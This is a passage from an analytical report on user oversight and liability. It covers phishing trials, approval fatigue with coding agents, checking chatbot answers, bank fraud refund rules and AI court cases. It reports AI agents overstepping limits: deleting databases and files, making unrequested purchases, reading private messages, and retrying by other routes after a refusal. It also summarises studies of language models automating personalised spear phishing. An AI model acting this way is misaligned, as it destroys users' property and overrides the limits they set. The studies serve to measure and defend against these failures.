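The effect was small partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than colleagues who left theirs unfinished. This could be a selection effect, since people who patiently answer questions about fake emails may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues reply that the exercise itself may have taught something, because completing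 a plain page of text brought no such benefit. But the exercise probably selected for patience more strongly, as it required an answer to every question, while the plain page took only a scroll and a click.

The trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not stolen passwords. Some people in the control group may have guessed from the error message that they had been careless, which would make the training look a little less useful than it was. Even with these limitations, an improvement of 1.7 points does not make the training a strong defence.

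Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company through eight test emails over 15 months. Employees fell for an email if they typed in a password or switched on the hidden program in an attachment. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page when they did so. That half fell for 2,730 emails, and the other half for 2,155. One possible reason is that the page made employees feel protected. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence.

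Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. They sent three test emails to 4,554 employees. In one group, people who failed a test saw a training page. In another, they got only a stern email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean a compulsory course. The control group got no follow-up. Of the 127 people in the control group who failed at least one test, 10 failed all three, compared with 1 of 151 in the training group and 2 of 136 in the email group. Those numbers are very small, but the email also reduced repeated clicking, by more than the training page did. Lain and colleagues concluded that people fall for phishing more because they aren't paying attention than because they lack knowledge. Offering employees chocolate for reporting the emails didn't make them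 less likely to be fooled.

The 15-month trial also found that a short banner saying an email looked suspicious worked much better than training. Employees without a banner fell for 2,994 emails, and an equally large group with the short banner fell for 998. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion was not significantly better. However, the company put banners only on its own test emails, so a banner was never a false alarm. Real filters make mistakes, so people would probably learn to ignore some of the warnings.

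The other success was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported only about 9% of the test emails, but some reported them quickly. From the timing, Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 people received the same fake email, the security team would get between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. Employees were still reporting at the same rate after 15 months.

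The same workforce did badly at keeping attackers out and well at raising the alarm. In Varian's terms, the first job depends on the least careful employee and the second on the most alert one.

### When AI writes the email

The employees in these trials received mass mailings with no personal details. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to one person, used to take too much work to try on thousands of people, but language models have removed most of that work.

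*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university. A program searched the web for each person's email address, and small language models wrote a profile of the person and then an email to suit it, for about three cents a message. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. Emails from a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people had the highest click rate, 24.2%.

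The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of personalisation, because the personalised emails went only to people with an online presence, while most of the generic ones went to people without one. Among people with an online presence, generic emails got between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group. On the other hand, the university had told everyone that a test was coming, and Czybik and colleagues used only models small enough to run on a single graphics card. A real attacker would give no notice and could use a better model.

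Better models may already write as persuasively as people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 101 participants in which 54% clicked on links in fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts, but not the gap between either of them and the control group.

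Employees have long learned to distrust emails that look clumsy or impersonal. In a rating study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found AI-written emails realistic and not very suspicious. The more personal an email was, the less they suspected it. They were rating examples rather than reading their own email, so the study doesn't show how many would have clicked, but it suggests that the advice to look for clumsiness is out of date.

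### Approving an agent's actions

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. Until recently, most of the evidence for it came from other kinds of warnings, but in 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that closely resembles Priya's afternoon.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command appeared in one of the prompts, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts.

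Anthropic sells the agent, and it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer whose firm depends on a database would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful, and the commands were chosen to be obvious. The exact figure probably doesn't apply to Priya's office. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers who saw the command late had no less at stake than those who saw it early.

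The earlier calculation about layers of defence assumed that Priya wrongly approved one destructive command in 20. At the testers' rate, she would approve about 17 in 20. If the host still failed to recover deleted data one time in 50, the firm would permanently lose its data about once in 58 destructive commands instead of once in 1,000.

Data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts, which by itself doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. More tellingly, 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands an agent types into the computer. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the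 flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those under the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen which way to work and another AI model graded the harm.

People understandably turn off approval prompts when an agent would otherwise show them hundreds in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid that many prompts. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, but not the dangerous code inside the script. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not have revealed the danger. Because people post reports when something has gone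 wrong, these cases show how approval can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

People miss many threats even when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or refuse commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed a third of the threats. The game's developer agrees with critics that some of the prompts were ambiguous, because the risk depended on how the computer was set up. That criticism is fair, but real prompts are often ambiguous in the same way.

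People with no background in software did fairly well at an easier version of this job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually refused about 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

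That is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's professionals caught dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and every prompt gave the amount, recipient or data involved in plain words. Their errors were also less clear-cut. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, but a participant who let the assistant spend $12 on travel insurance may have wanted the insurance.

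*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents had done. Watching is a reasonable substitute for close review when mistakes unfold slowly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

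Refusing a request may not end the danger either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. A user who correctly refuses may therefore have to recognise the same danger again in a different command. The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve because they are tired or have a deadline.

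### Checking an answer

An approval prompt at least shows the user that there is a decision to make. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to decide without a prompt whether it needs checking, and then how to do it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to that of the man with two medicines. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

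When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people without a chatbot.

Some failures happened because users left out symptoms that mattered. Others happened because the models often mentioned a relevant condition along with several others, and users didn't recognise which one to take seriously. A warning to check the answer wouldn't help with either problem. A user who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters won't mention it, and won't notice that the answer ignores it.

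The participants were healthy people reading about invented patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. A chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms would remove much of the first problem, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The trial's more durable finding is that a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how well people will do with it, so a company that tests only the model can't know whether its customers benefit.

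Newer studies of AI agents have found that people have similar trouble checking the agents' work. In the first stage of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people often decided whether to examine an agent's output further based on whether it visibly worked. This is a sensible way to catch a broken button on a web page, but it misses a wrong tax calculation in a program that runs smoothly.

Clearer presentation may not be enough to fix this. In one of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people used an interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. With so few people, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds, such an interface could do harm, because confident users are less likely to ask anyone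 else.

Lawyers can check an AI's answers more easily than patients can, at least for invented cases, because anyone with access to court records can find out in a few minutes whether a cited case exists.

### Whether AI literacy helps

If people check badly because they don't understand AI, teaching them about it should help. AI literacy usually means knowing roughly how these systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly.

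Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this directly in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. High-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of the students, chosen at random, had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and what its limits are. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions. A longer course might do better, but the result shows how general caution can go wrong. Learning that ChatGPT makes mistakes gave students a reason to trust it less overall, but no way to tell which suggestions were wrong.

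Bad advice from AI can mislead even people with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

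Knowing more about AI can also come with overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test using AI. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, and technical knowledge of AI isn't the same as practice in catching its errors.

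These three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and none followed people for months in their own work. They give a company little reason to expect that a course, or a warning under the chat window that AI can make mistakes, will lead users to find those mistakes. AI literacy may well help people choose what to use a chatbot for, which none of the studies measured.

### Why people do some of these tasks well

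Frequency explains part of the difference. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single working session, and something similar seems to happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects over the same period, the approval rate for human-written changes fell. The reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents' code was good, and the study doesn't establish how much of the code they approved was faulty. But reviewers who had come to trust the code for good reasons would still be less likely to notice a rare faulty change.

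Feedback matters too, and approval prompts provide almost none. If Priya approves thirty harmless commands without reading them, nothing bad happens, and she learns that reading is unnecessary. In the 15-month phishing trial, employees who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email went on to report more. In the later trial, employees who heard nothing after failing a test were the most likely to keep failing. A user who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer may not see the consequences for weeks, or may never connect them with the chatbot.

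Yan's study gives the clearest evidence about knowledge, because the same people made all the decisions in one sitting, with the same kind of prompt. Of the 34 participants who reviewed each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They needed no training to see the difference, because they knew what they were willing to let strangers read. Similarly, Anthropic's customers reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and the user is the best judge of that. Plans also come up less often than commands, which may explain some of the gap, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because the agent made a mistake.

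Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, names four things people need to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over them, and time to step in. An approval prompt provides control and time, because the user can refuse and the agent waits for an answer. Priya lacked a sufficient view, because the prompt cut off the name of the database. The man with two medicines doesn't know enough about medicines to use the ample control and time he has.

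On this evidence, users are fairly good at saying what they want, judging a plan, and refusing an action that obviously affects their own money or reputation. They are also good at raising the alarm when only one of many users needs to do so. They are bad at finding one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, recognising a message written to deceive them in particular, and judging answers they asked for because they didn't know them. Terms of use that require people to verify every answer and supervise every action mostly demand the kinds of work users are bad at.

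Yan also tested whether users could do the first kind in advance and be spared the second. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set a rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or have the assistant ask. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which put off the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the excessive ones, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action individually. Yan had recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't perfectly random. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected, as the training page had done for some of the employees who saw it. Most of them knew what mattered to them but still preferred not to commit until the assistant asked.

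## Does making companies pay lead to safer products?

Making AI companies pay for harm won't necessarily make their products safer. A company may treat the claims as a running cost, fight them in court, or stop serving the customers most likely to make them. Users miss most dangerous commands and many wrong answers, which is a reason to place losses on the company as the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But that argument depends on companies choosing prevention when it is cheaper. AI liability is too new to know how developers would respond, so the best evidence comes from older industries that blamed their customers.

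### Phantom withdrawals

In the 1980s and early 1990s, bank customers in the United States and Britain complained about cash-machine withdrawals they hadn't made. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how the two countries handled these complaints. An American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was cheating, though customers who were slow to report a stolen card could still lose some of the money. British banks said that their systems were never at fault, so the customer must be lying, mistaken, or the victim of a friend or relative. According to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*, the banks most often suspected the customer's spouse, and they took some persistent complainants to court for deception.

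The American rule gave banks a reason to find out who had really withdrawn the money. Anderson credits it with promoting security technology such as encryption and video cameras. It also led to some false claims, but these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

In Britain, bank employees who stole from customers were unlikely to be caught, because their managers didn't believe the victims. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff could expect about two thefts of cards and PINs by employees every working day. The thieves usually withdrew the money from machines near the customer's home, and the banks took this as evidence that the customer had been careless. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see patterns of fraud.

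British banks also did not know how often their cash machines went wrong. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. After hundreds of customers sued, the official estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a machine every week for 50 years would have a problem at some point.

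Thirteen years later, Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* reported that British banks had "spent more on security and suffered more fraud" than American ones. It attributed this to moral hazard among bank staff, who grew careless because nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

This is a good explanation of how blaming customers can make a system worse, but weak evidence of how much worse. Anderson and Moore give no figures for spending or fraud, and Anderson was also an expert for the customers who were suing. The American rule didn't make every bank diligent. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only about 300 processing centres had installed the tamper-resistant devices that the card networks expected them to use.

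### Britain's refund rule

Britain later ran a much better-documented test with authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a seller or a bank employee. For years, many banks refused refunds because the customer had approved the payment, much as Priya approved the deletion.

Since 7 October 2024, the customer's bank has had to refund most such payments, usually within five working days, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. The rule covers transfers between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct up to £100, or refuse the claim if the customer was grossly negligent, which means much more than ordinarily careless, for instance in ignoring its warnings. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam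 harder to resist.

Some banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members returned 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at most other firms. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, even though the criminals used accounts those banks had opened. If liability changes behaviour, receiving banks and firms outside the code should have changed the most.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. One firm outside the code described a review led by its chief executive, after which it installed new fraud-detection models, held back risky payments and rewrote its warnings.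 Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

The total value of these scams was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. Banks as a group paid out about as much as before because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total.

The rule took effect everywhere on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The worst firms might also have improved without it, since some had weak controls and regulators were already watching them. But they had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best firms, and bad luck can't explain a gap that large. The pattern, together with what the firms said about their own decisions, makes it likely that the rule caused a good part of the fall.

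It is less clear whether the policy was worth the money. Frontier Economics compared the fall in fraud with the banks' extra spending on prevention and paperwork, then added two less certain items to the comparison.

| Change since the rule | Benefit or cost per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams observed so far | +£73 million |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims report late | +£18 million |
| Growth in scams using foreign accounts, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
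| Banks' extra costs | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Total | −£4 million to +£8 million |

The third item matters because the rule doesn't cover payments abroad, which gave criminals a reason to ask for them. Losses to scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule did more good than harm, since fraud would probably have grown without it. The figures also leave out the distress that victims were spared. But a policy can reduce the harm it covers by a fifth and still only roughly break even.

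More recent totals look worse. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, reports losses of £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. These figures include foreign payments and larger businesses. They also count a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of fake investments take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were for scams from before the rule.

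That delay doesn't fully explain the 25% rise in cases in the first half of 2026. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and buyers usually notice that within weeks. More victims may now know that they can claim, or criminals may have adapted. The evaluation's data end in September 2025, so they don't show whether the early improvement has lasted.

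### Whether bank customers became careless

The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, although opponents of the rule had warned that people would stop worrying about scams if someone else paid. In the rule's first 18 months, banks refused about 3% of claims for lack of care (PSR, 2026).

The refusal rate is a poor measure of customers' caution, though, because it depends on what banks can prove. Some banks told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims under this exception, and others refused none. The number of small purchase scams also rose in the spring and summer of 2025. This could be because shoppers who expected a refund took less care, or because criminals sought payments too small to attract a bank's attention.

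A better reason to doubt that customers became less careful is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. A refund can't make people careless if they don't expect one, but the effect could appear later, as awareness grows. For now, outright cheating looks rare. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, although a few banks suspect more cheating than they can prove.

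Banks complain with more reason that they alone must pay. UK Finance traces 66% of cases in 2025 to online sources, such as social media and marketplaces, and 17% to phone networks. When it shared intelligence with one large platform, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. UK Finance represents the companies that would save money if others contributed, but its argument is consistent with the theory. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, but only the platform can take down the advert that prompted it. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the rule.

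### The nut behind the wheel

For decades, American carmakers and safety campaigners blamed most road deaths on bad driving, or "the nut behind the wheel", as the phrase went. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader argued that even if drivers caused crashes, designers determined what happened to the people inside. A rigid steering column, for example, could spear a driver who might otherwise have survived the collision, and engineers already knew how to build one that collapsed.

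Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, which led to federal standards requiring new cars to have safety features such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. That same year, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that carmakers didn't have to design cars for collisions, because colliding is not a car's intended purpose. Two years later, another federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that collisions are foreseeable, so carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Most courts eventually followed *Larsen*.

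Federal figures show 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966, 3.35 in 1980 and 1.26 in 2023. This drop alone doesn't show that making companies responsible worked, because the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to 5.1 in 1960, a faster yearly decline than the one since 1966. Roads, emergency medicine and drivers' experience improved throughout the century. But the rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s and was rising when Congress acted.

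Studies of particular devices give better evidence, because they compare similar crashes in cars with and without the device. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, used such comparisons in a 2015 report by Charles Kahane to estimate that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

Carmakers installed seat belts, but drivers still had to fasten them, and in the early 1980s only about one in seven did. Regulators had required that 1974 models not start until the front belts were fastened, but drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within a year. Use rose above 90% only after states began fining people who didn't buckle up. The device that saved the most lives therefore needed duties on both makers and users. But fastening a belt takes two seconds and is the same on every trip, so it is far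 easier than judging the thirty-first approval prompt.

The effect of liability on car safety is also hard to isolate, because new standards, lawsuits and bad publicity all arrived within a few years of one another. John Graham, who studied several car safety improvements for *The Liability Maze* (1991), found little evidence that lawsuits had been necessary, though he thought they had sometimes sped up the improvements. The history mainly supports the claim that carmakers could do a great deal to reduce harm they had blamed on drivers.

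### Peltzman's objection

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that new car safety standards had saved no lives overall. Engineers had estimated that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without regulation, and found that actual deaths after 1966 were about as high as predicted. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died. He suggested that drivers who felt safer drove faster or took more risks, which shifted some of the danger to pedestrians.

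Later researchers mostly found a much smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit of safer cars. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced compulsory seat belt laws. Cohen and Einav found that the laws reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had claimed, and they found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. Peltzman's prediction also depended heavily on the assumption that the earlier pattern would continue.

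Peltzman's drivers had better physical protection, which is different from having someone else pay for the damage. The evidence that people are less careful when someone else pays is somewhat stronger. Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that "no-fault" insurance laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised traffic deaths by about 6%, although other studies have found otherwise.

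Small aircraft offer a closer parallel to product liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against their makers over planes at least 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less frequent among planes past that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the maker.

These results fit the earlier point that moral hazard matters less where people can't foresee the danger. A pilot decides whether to fly in bad weather and how often to service the engine, while a scam victim doesn't know she is in danger. Users of AI agents are like the pilot when they decide how much access to grant, and like the scam victim when they face one bad command among dozens of good ones.

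Peltzman's own argument applies to AI differently. If agents make fewer mistakes, people will trust them with more valuable accounts and watch them less, giving up some of the added safety for convenience. Users may reasonably want that trade, but the caterer who lost her wedding contract gets none of the convenience.

### Would it work for AI?

A disputed withdrawal, or a payment someone was tricked into making, appears on a bank statement with a date and an amount. Damage by AI agents is often nearly as easy to measure. When an agent deletes a database or buys the wrong ticket, there is usually a log of the action and a way to price the loss. Harm from wrong answers is much harder to measure. If the man who took two medicines falls ill, his doctor may never learn about the chatbot, and to make a claim he would have to show that he would have acted differently without it.

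Liability can improve poor records, so they are not a decisive objection to it. British banks didn't count phantom withdrawals while they could dismiss them, but today they have to report their scam claims in a standard form. A developer that had to pay for deleted files would soon know how often its agents deleted them. The British rule also gives banks no reason to stay ignorant, because they have to pay whether or not they knew about the scam.

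Companies also respond faster if they already know what to do. Banks could already delay payments and close criminals' accounts, and carmakers already had designs for safer steering columns. Companies also know how to prevent some AI problems, including the loss of Priya's database. Her host is in much the same position as the bank that receives stolen money, so splitting the cost between the developer and the host would give both a reason to act.

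Prompt injection and false answers have no complete fix yet, so to make AI products safer, liability would have to encourage research. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers and found that those with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products, but that the relationship reversed when costs were very high. Nobody knows at what level of liability costs it would reverse for AI companies.

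AI probably differs most from banking in companies' ability to pay. For most payment firms in Frontier Economics' sample, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. For the worst affected, they rose by 2.6%. Banks also face many small, mostly separate scams, which makes next year's refund costs fairly predictable.

Losses from AI may not be independent, because millions of people use the same model. In the earlier example, a million users each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing $10,000. If their losses are independent, the developer will owe about $10 million every year. If instead a single flaw hits all of them at once, in one year out of a thousand, the average is still $10 million a year, but the developer will owe $10 billion in that one year, which few companies could pay. Anderson and Moore point out that insurers dislike such risks, and doubt that even Microsoft could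 buy cover if the law made vendors bear the risks of their software.

A cap on each claim, like Britain's £85,000, wouldn't help here, because every claim is small. A cap on the total would keep the developer in business but leave most victims without full compensation. Liability therefore works better for ordinary, scattered mistakes than for rare disasters, and it can do little about a free model that nobody is paid to maintain.

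### What companies might withdraw

Companies can also avoid liability by selling less. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, then started again after Congress limited its liability in 1994. Demand for new planes had also been weak, so lawsuits may not have been the only cause. In the mid-1980s, several American companies stopped making the whooping cough vaccine after parents sued over brain damage, which later research mostly failed to link to the vaccine.

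British banks have responded to the refund rule mainly by delaying and questioning more payments, especially transfers abroad, cryptocurrency purchases and payments by customers who seem vulnerable. Some people in the industry fear that firms will stop serving risky customers. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of serious harm so far, and use of the payment system has kept growing. But Frontier's data cover only a year, and the fraud figures don't include customers whose banks turn them away.

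AI companies could restrict their services more easily than banks could. A developer that had to pay for every medical mistake could have its chatbot refuse all questions about medicines, limit its agents to large businesses, or demand proof of identity from everyone. If the chatbot refused, the man with two medicines would have to ring a pharmacist, which might be better for him. But someone who couldn't reach a pharmacist at midnight would be worse off, and might turn to a worse chatbot whose maker had no money to lose in a lawsuit.

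Liability also makes developers pay for the harm they cause without rewarding them for the harm they prevent. Suppose a free chatbot's advice prevents a hundred serious drug reactions and causes one. The developer would have to pay for that one reaction, so it might withdraw a feature that does far more good than harm. If users paid for the chatbot, the developer would have some reason to keep the feature, but the revenue would usually be much less than the feature is worth to the people it protects.

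In 1986, Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. A small tax on each dose pays for it, and families can claim without proving that the maker was careless. The fund kept vaccines on the market and paid injured children, but because every maker of a given vaccine pays the same tax, the fund does little to reward the maker with the safest product.

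## How courts divide fault between AI companies and users

Liability can only push companies towards safer products if they can't shift the loss back onto users in court. Several companies have tried, arguing that the user believed an obvious mistake, looked away or broke the terms of use. Only three of the cases below have produced a decision on who was at fault. A customer won one, OpenAI won another, and in the third a jury divided the blame between a driver and Tesla.

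The other cases are weaker evidence of what the law requires. A pleading sets out what one side hopes to prove. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case at the start has only assumed that the claimant's allegations are true. A settlement ends the dispute without a finding of fault.

| Case | What the user did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Believed a chatbot's wrong answer | Decided in 2024: airline liable |
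| Walters v. OpenAI | Checked a false answer and rejected it | Decided in 2025: OpenAI not liable |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Looked away from the road | 2025 verdict: driver 67% at fault, Tesla 33%; appealed |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Aged 14, grew attached to a chatbot | Early ruling for the family in 2025; settled in 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Aged 16, discussed suicide with ChatGPT | Pleadings |
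| Florida State University shooting | Allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare an attack | Pleadings |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Various, with an emphasis on children | Filed in October 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | No end user | Filed in November 2026 |

### Believing a wrong answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

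Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. It also denied liability for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

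The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, since it gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. But the result makes sense because an airline can check its own fare rules far more easily than each passenger can.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters, who had never used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for defamation over what the chatbot told a journalist. In 2023 the journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, but then described the document anyway. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and never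 published it.

Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and other signs that it might be wrong. She also found that Walters had offered no evidence of what more a careful developer would have done, and that he had suffered no damage. Each of these findings was enough to defeat the claim, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would have won on its warnings alone.

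The warnings protected OpenAI even against a stranger who had never agreed to its terms, because defamation depends on how readers understand a statement, and a warning affects how they understand it. The man with two medicines differs from both claimants because he believed the answer, as Moffatt did, but had also seen a warning, as Riehl had. A court would have to decide whether a general warning was enough when the company knew that people would rely on such answers anyway.

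### Looking away from the road

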